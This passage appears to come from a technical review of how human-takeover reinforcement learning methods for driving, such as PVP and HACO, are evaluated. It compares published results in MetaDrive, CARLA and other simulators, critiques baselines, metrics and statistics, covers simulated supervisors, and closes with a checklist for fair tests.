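An agent that trains and tests on the same road can succeed by memorising its bends. iDDQN, for example, earned far less reward on a road it had not seen than in its training area. In MetaDrive, Li and colleagues trained HACO on 50 scenes and tested it on another 50, and Peng and colleagues did the same with PVP. In CARLA, however, PVP trained and tested on random routes in the same town, so those scores may partly reflect memory of the town. New random maps aren't a very hard test either, because they have the same types of road and traffic as the training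 maps. It is worth changing the traffic too, as Wu and colleagues did by testing Hug-DRL with motorcycles and buses.

### What to measure

| Measure | What it counts | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | Test drives that reach the destination | Crashes on the way |
| Route completion | Average share of the route covered | Whether any drive reached the end |
| Test crashes | Collisions per test drive | Whether the car got anywhere |
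| Training crashes | Collisions during the whole of training | How long training took |
| Human effort | Steps under human control | Watching, practice and failed attempts |

No single measure is enough to evaluate an agent. An agent that covers 90 per cent of every route and then leaves the road has 90 per cent route completion and no successes. Li and colleagues, who developed C-HAC, trained a policy by cloning human driving. It crashed 0.12 times per test drive, compared with 0.39 for the people it copied, but it never reached its destination.

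Crash counts depend on the simulator's rules. In MetaDrive, a car can hit a cone and still finish. Every step of contact adds one to the count, so one long scrape may count as several crashes. Total reward is useful only for comparing agents under the same reward function.

### The baselines a fair test needs

One baseline should be the same learning algorithm without human input. For PVP this is TD3, and the gap between the two is the best estimate of what the human takeovers added. The test should also include a stronger algorithm if one exists, because anyone choosing a method wants to know the best alternative.

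Human takeovers prevent crashes during training, so the baselines also need to include an algorithm designed to avoid crashes without human help. This is usually a *Lagrangian* method, which raises the penalty for crashes while the agent exceeds a set crash limit and lowers it when the agent stays below the limit.

Two more baselines should get as much human driving as the takeover method, but as demonstrations. One is behaviour cloning, and the other is reinforcement learning with the demonstrations in its replay buffer, such as RLPD. If the takeover method can't beat the second baseline, a person doesn't need to supervise the agent during training.

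The test should include other methods that learn from human takeovers, because a new method's success may come from the takeovers rather than from how it uses them. People should also drive the test roads with the same controls as the agent. If they succeed in 97 per cent of drives, an agent that succeeds in 95 per cent has little left to gain.

### PVP's results in MetaDrive

The table shows Peng and colleagues' results for MetaDrive, where people took over with a keyboard. The figure after ± is the standard deviation between training runs. Human-guided methods with no ± figure were run only once. PPO is a common on-policy algorithm, CPO is another method with a crash limit, and GAIL learns to imitate the demonstrators while practising in the simulator.

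| Method | Human steps | Total steps | Training crashes | Crashes per test drive | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | – | 1,000,000 | 2,760 | 0.73 | 82 ± 18 |
| TD3 | – | 1,000,000 | 1,740 | 0.47 | 70 ± 9 |
| PPO | – | 1,000,000 | 24,340 | 3.41 | 69 ± 8 |
| SAC, Lagrangian | – | 1,000,000 | 1,840 | 0.72 | 73 ± 29 |
| PPO, Lagrangian | – | 1,000,000 | 11,640 | 1.18 | 51 ± 17 |
| CPO | – | 1,000,000 | 4,360 | 1.71 | 21 ± 29 |
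| Behaviour cloning | 30,000 | – | – | 2.17 | 7.3 ± 2 |
| GAIL | 30,000 | 2,000,000 | 25,900 | 1.31 | 0 |
| HG-DAgger | 39,000 | 51,000 | 56 | 1.98 | 4.5 |
| IWR | 35,800 | 45,000 | 52 | 1.46 | 46.5 |
| HACO | 19,200 | 40,000 | 130 | 1.65 | 13.9 |
| PVP | 14,600 | 40,000 | 77 | 0.90 | 85.7 ± 4 |
| Human driver | 30,000 | – | 39 | 0.39 | 97 |

PVP's final success rate is 3.7 points higher than SAC's, but this difference is too small to be meaningful. SAC's success rate had a standard deviation of 18 points across five runs, so its average has a standard error of about 8 points. PVP's agent also wasn't safer in testing, averaging 0.90 crashes per drive, compared with 0.73 for SAC and 0.47 for TD3.

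PVP's clear advantage over SAC was that it needed less training. It took 40,000 steps, or 67 minutes of driving at ten steps a second, while SAC took a million steps, or 28 hours. SAC also had 36 times as many crashes during training.

Nearly all of the difference in crashes comes from PVP's shorter training. Per 1,000 steps, PVP crashed 1.9 times, SAC 2.8 times and TD3 1.7 times. This comparison is slightly unfair to PVP, since the averages for SAC and TD3 include a long period in which those agents could already drive. Still, the supervisor was far from perfect at preventing crashes. The keyboard may be partly responsible, as PVP had 12 training crashes in a run with a steering wheel and 21 in one with a gamepad. The agent trained with the wheel succeeded in 81 per cent of test drives, and the one trained with the gamepad in 92 per cent.

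PVP's small spread might be a second advantage. A method whose runs all end near 86 per cent is more useful than one that sometimes fails badly, even if their averages are the same. But measuring a spread well takes many runs, and the human-guided methods had fewer than the others.

PVP also learned without the reward that SAC and TD3 received. This matters on tasks where nobody can write a good reward, but MetaDrive already has one.

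The table has no baseline that learns from both the reward and demonstrations. Li and colleagues came closest in their HACO experiments with CQL, which learned from an hour of recorded human driving and its rewards. It reached 11 per cent, but without any practice driving during training. These experiments therefore do not show that 14,600 steps of takeovers help more than adding 14,600 demonstrated steps to SAC's buffer.

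### CARLA, GTA V and MiniGrid

In CARLA, Peng and colleagues used a steering wheel and compared fewer methods:

| Method | Human steps | Total steps | Route completion (%) | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | – | 1,000,000 | 24 | 0 |
| TD3 | – | 1,000,000 | 11 | 0 |
| Behaviour cloning | 5,000 | – | 42 | 20 |
| HG-DAgger | 6,800 | 24,000 | 64 | 47 |
| IWR | 5,700 | 24,000 | 69 | 60 |
| HACO | 4,800 | 24,000 | 52 | 40 |
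| PVP | 6,600 | 24,000 | 92 | 73 |

PVP's lead is clearer in route completion than in success rate. If each score came from 15 drives, PVP succeeded in only two more drives than IWR.

The zero success rates for reinforcement learning look suspicious. When Li and colleagues tested HACO in CARLA, PPO succeeded in 35 per cent of drives after half as many training steps, in a town it had never seen. HACO also reached 35 per cent there, but it used 8,000 training steps compared with PPO's 500,000 and had 12 safety violations in testing compared with PPO's 81. The routes and rewards may have differed between the two sets of experiments. But a baseline that never succeeds may have unsuitable settings, so beating it is weak evidence that a new method is better.

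In *Grand Theft Auto V*, the PVP agent trained on two scenes and drove in a third. TD3 needed 300,000 steps to perform about as well as PVP did after 20,000. In MiniGrid, a grid world, the agent has to find and open a door before it can reach its goal in the next room. PVP solved this task, while DQN, the same type of algorithm without human input, failed. People had an advantage in MiniGrid because the screen showed them the agent's next action before they decided whether to take over, which there is no time for in driving.

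### HACO's two scores

HACO's 13.9 per cent is hard to reconcile with its original result of 83 per cent in the same simulator. The next table includes two more scores from Cai and colleagues, who used HACO as a baseline for Predictive Preference Learning.

| Experiment | Supervisor and controls | Human steps | Total steps | HACO's success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HACO's own paper | Person, steering wheel | 8,300 | 30,000 | 83 |
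| PVP's paper | Person, steering wheel | 21,200 | 40,000 | 35.5 |
| PVP's paper | Person, keyboard | 19,200 | 40,000 | 13.9 |
| PVP's paper | Person, gamepad | 28,400 | 40,000 | 0 |
| Cai and colleagues | Person, gamepad | 6,300 | 10,000 | 11 |
| Cai and colleagues | Program | 2,600 | 10,000 | 36 |

The input device explains part of the gap. Peng and colleagues observed that people tend to push a gamepad's stick as far as it will go. HACO sets no upper limit on the value of a human action, so it learns these extreme movements quickly. A steering wheel produces gentler input, and HACO did best with it. But the original experiment also used a wheel, so a gap of almost 50 points remains even with the same type of device.

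The repeat also used different settings from the original. Its updates used batches of 128 steps and a learning rate of 0.0003, compared with 1,024 steps and 0.0001 in the original. One setting of the loss that ranks human actions above the agent's was 1 in the repeat and 10 in the original.

The people may also have supervised differently. They controlled 28 per cent of the steps in the original experiment and 53 per cent in the repeat with a wheel. In the original paper, HACO's success dropped to 40 per cent when people took over rarely and for longer, which is close to the 35.5 per cent here. But a high share of human control could just as well result from an agent that drives badly. No experiment changed these things one at a time, so the cause remains unknown. Inexperience with the method probably doesn't explain the difference, because Peng was one of HACO's developers.

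Scores for other baselines also vary between papers. IWR scored 64 per cent in HACO's paper, 46.5 in PVP's and 70 in the experiments that Li and colleagues ran for C-HAC. HG-DAgger scored 4, 4.5 and 30 per cent respectively. In the C-HAC experiments, SAC reached 74 per cent and had 8,860 training crashes, three times as many as in PVP's table. The SAC and PPO results in PVP's table are identical to those in HACO's, so they apparently come from the same runs. Given the variation between papers, researchers should run every baseline themselves, with the same maps, people and controls, instead of copying a score from an earlier paper.

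### How scores come out too high

A program usually saves many versions of the agent during training. Peng and colleagues tested each version and reported the best one, which favours lucky scores. If 20 saved versions each drive 20 test routes with a true success rate of 70 per cent, the best score will average about 88 per cent. To avoid this, researchers can choose a version using a separate set of validation roads and then run only that version on the test roads.

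Too few training runs are a bigger problem, especially when each run takes a person an hour. If a method has a success rate of $p$, its true rate varies between runs with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, and researchers train $m$ agents and test each on $n$ drives, the standard error of the average is roughly

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{m} + \frac{p(1-p)}{mn}}$$

With $p = 0.8$, $\sigma = 0.1$, three training runs and 50 test drives per run, the standard error is 6.6 points. Ten times as many test drives would lower it only to 5.9, while ten training runs with 50 drives each would lower it to 3.6. Test drives are easy to add, but they can't make up for too few training runs. Cai and colleagues set a reasonable example with five runs per method and 50 drives per run.

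Differences between supervisors add to the uncertainty. Having each person train an agent with every method, in a random order, helps because a skilled supervisor then benefits all the methods equally. Even then, if only five people take part and all five train a better agent with the new method, a simple sign test gives p = 0.06.

The supervisors should be outsiders, ideally without knowing which method they are training, as in the main Hug-DRL experiment. A method's inventors know exactly which input it needs, so having them as supervisors was a weakness of COACH's TurtleBot test.

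Published figures for human effort leave out a lot of the time people spend. PVP's 14,600 human steps amount to 24 minutes of driving, but the person had to watch for all 67 minutes of training and had practised beforehand. Testing different settings of the method may take many more sessions, and researchers seldom report them.

Unequal tuning can also make a baseline look weak. If researchers try ten settings for their own method and one for each baseline, part of their method's lead comes from the extra tuning. Every method should get the same number of tuning attempts, and baselines that need no human input should train until they stop improving.

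### Driving agents that learn without human data

Reinforcement learning alone can be a much stronger baseline than the agents trained for a million steps in MetaDrive. In *self-play*, the agent trains in traffic made up of copies of itself, so the other drivers improve along with it. The best-known example in driving is Gigaflow, the system in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025). *TerraZero* (2026) calls it the most comprehensive demonstration of self-play for driving, but objects that Gigaflow trained only on synthetic maps and with vehicles that all handled alike.

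*Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* describes training at a much larger scale than the takeover experiments. Its policy, modelled on Gigaflow, trained for 25 billion agent steps, 25,000 times as many as SAC in PVP's table. That policy then served as the teacher for agents that drive from camera images. The best of these agents had higher route completion than all the baselines without copying any human driving, but it covered only half of each route on average.

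Self-play may not be essential. *DriveZero* (2026) compared reinforcement learning in which the policy drove a single car with self-play, in which it also drove up to ten of the surrounding cars. Self-play had no consistent advantage, even with twice as many updates.

PVP's results therefore show that takeovers help when an agent can take only a few tens of thousands of steps, as may be the case on a physical vehicle. They don't establish that an agent in a fast simulator needs a person to learn to drive, because none of the MetaDrive experiments compared the takeover method with large-scale reinforcement learning on the same test roads.

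That test would also need other drivers who behave like people. An agent trained only with copies of itself can learn to rely on them giving way. Sisask and colleagues' policies did worse than Gigaflow on two driving benchmarks, partly because they relied too much on other vehicles cooperating and ignored stop signs. *SPACeR* (2025) describes this departure from human behaviour as one of the main obstacles to using self-play on real roads, and rewards agents for driving as a large model of human traffic would.

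A small amount of human driving data may be enough to fix this. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) combines a simple reward for reaching the goal safely with a term that keeps the policy close to the driving in 30 minutes of human demonstrations. Training took 15 hours on one consumer graphics card, and the resulting policies coordinated with recorded human drivers who were not in the training data. The demonstrations took less time than a PVP supervisor spends watching one agent. This is probably the hardest baseline for takeover methods to beat in simulated traffic.

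### Simulated people

Because human runs are slow and expensive, researchers often replace the person with a program while they develop a method. Cai and colleagues ran experiments with both a person and a program, so the results can be compared. Their program was a driving policy trained on the reward for 20 million steps. It took over when the agent's predicted path led to a crash or off the road, or when the agent was too slow. All the agents trained for 10,000 steps. EIL is another method that imitates people's corrections.

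| Method | Success with people (%) | Success with the program (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive Preference Learning | 76 | 81 |
| PVP | 46 | 56 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 45 | 49 |
| EnsembleDAgger | 36 | 41 |
| IWR | 23 | 33 |
| HACO | 11 | 36 |
| EIL | 1 | 11 |

Every method did better when trained with the program than with people, although the program drove worse (83 per cent success against 95). The program was probably easier to learn from because it reacted on time and always followed the same rule. HACO gained the most, so a test with the program alone would have made it look three times as good as it was with people.

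The order of the methods hardly changed. *Spearman's rank correlation* measures such agreement between two rankings:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of methods and $d$ is the difference between a method's two ranks. Identical rankings give 1 and opposite ones give −1. Only IWR and HACO swap places in the table, so $\rho$ is 0.96.

Teegavarapu and colleagues tried to build a more realistic stand-in from their recordings of how people supervise robots. Since people tended to take over after progress had stalled or reversed, the chance of a takeover in their *progress-based model* depends on recent progress:

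$$P(\text{takeover}) = \begin{cases} p_1 & \text{if } V(s_t) - V(s_{t-k}) < \delta \\ p_2 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

$V$ is the value of a state according to a well-trained reference policy, $k$ is the number of steps to look back, and $\delta$ is the least progress the simulated person will accept. The researchers chose the $k$ and $\delta$ that best predicted real takeovers and set the two probabilities from how often people stepped in. After taking over, the simulated person acts like a half-trained policy that succeeds 50 to 70 per cent of the time, because real corrections are often poor. Takeover lengths come from the recordings, excluding the longest quarter.

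To check the progress-based model of human intervention, four people trained simulated robots on two tasks with six methods, for 48 runs in all. The researchers ranked the methods by final success, then repeated the experiment with three kinds of simulated person. The progress-based model gave the same ranking as the people, a correlation of 1.0. The other two gave different rankings. Taking over at random made HIL-SERL look better, and taking over after a poor action favoured HG-DAgger.

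Two rankings of six methods would match perfectly by chance once in 720 attempts if all orders were equally likely, but here they weren't. HIL-SERL and RLIF hardly learned anything in the time available, so almost any sensible stand-in would rank them near the bottom. Three of the other methods were closely related: Q-OIL, Q-OIL without its cloning term, and BC+RL, which is Q-OIL without its bonus. The human ranking is also uncertain because it comes from only four people, and swapping two neighbouring methods would lower the correlation to 0.94. The researchers had also fitted the model to recordings of similar tasks, where most of the takeovers it predicted never happened.

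The progress-based model is a promising way to choose which methods to try with people, but it can't replace the final human test. It also needs a reference policy that can already do the task, so it can't be used on unsolved tasks. Whichever model is used, the simulated corrections should vary in quality. In Teegavarapu and colleagues' experiments, most methods reached a high success rate with a perfect supervisor, and Q-OIL's lead was largest with weaker supervisors.

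### A checklist

When running a test or reading about one, check the following:

- The agent drives alone in the test, on roads that played no part in training or in choosing the saved version.
- The results include success, crashes in testing, crashes in training and human effort.
- The baselines include the same algorithm without people, the strongest available reinforcement learning, a method with a crash limit, cloning, reinforcement learning with demonstrations, other takeover methods and a human driver.
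- Methods that learn from people get equal amounts of human time, including demonstrations recorded beforehand.
- The researchers ran every baseline themselves and tuned it as carefully as their own method.
- Baselines without human input trained until they stopped improving, or the claim is only about short training.
- Each method has at least five training runs, and the report gives the spread between them.
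- Several people who did not invent the method supervised the agents, in a random order and with the same controls.
- The count of human hours includes watching, practice, resets and failed runs.
- Any result from a simulated person also holds with real people, at least for the main comparison.
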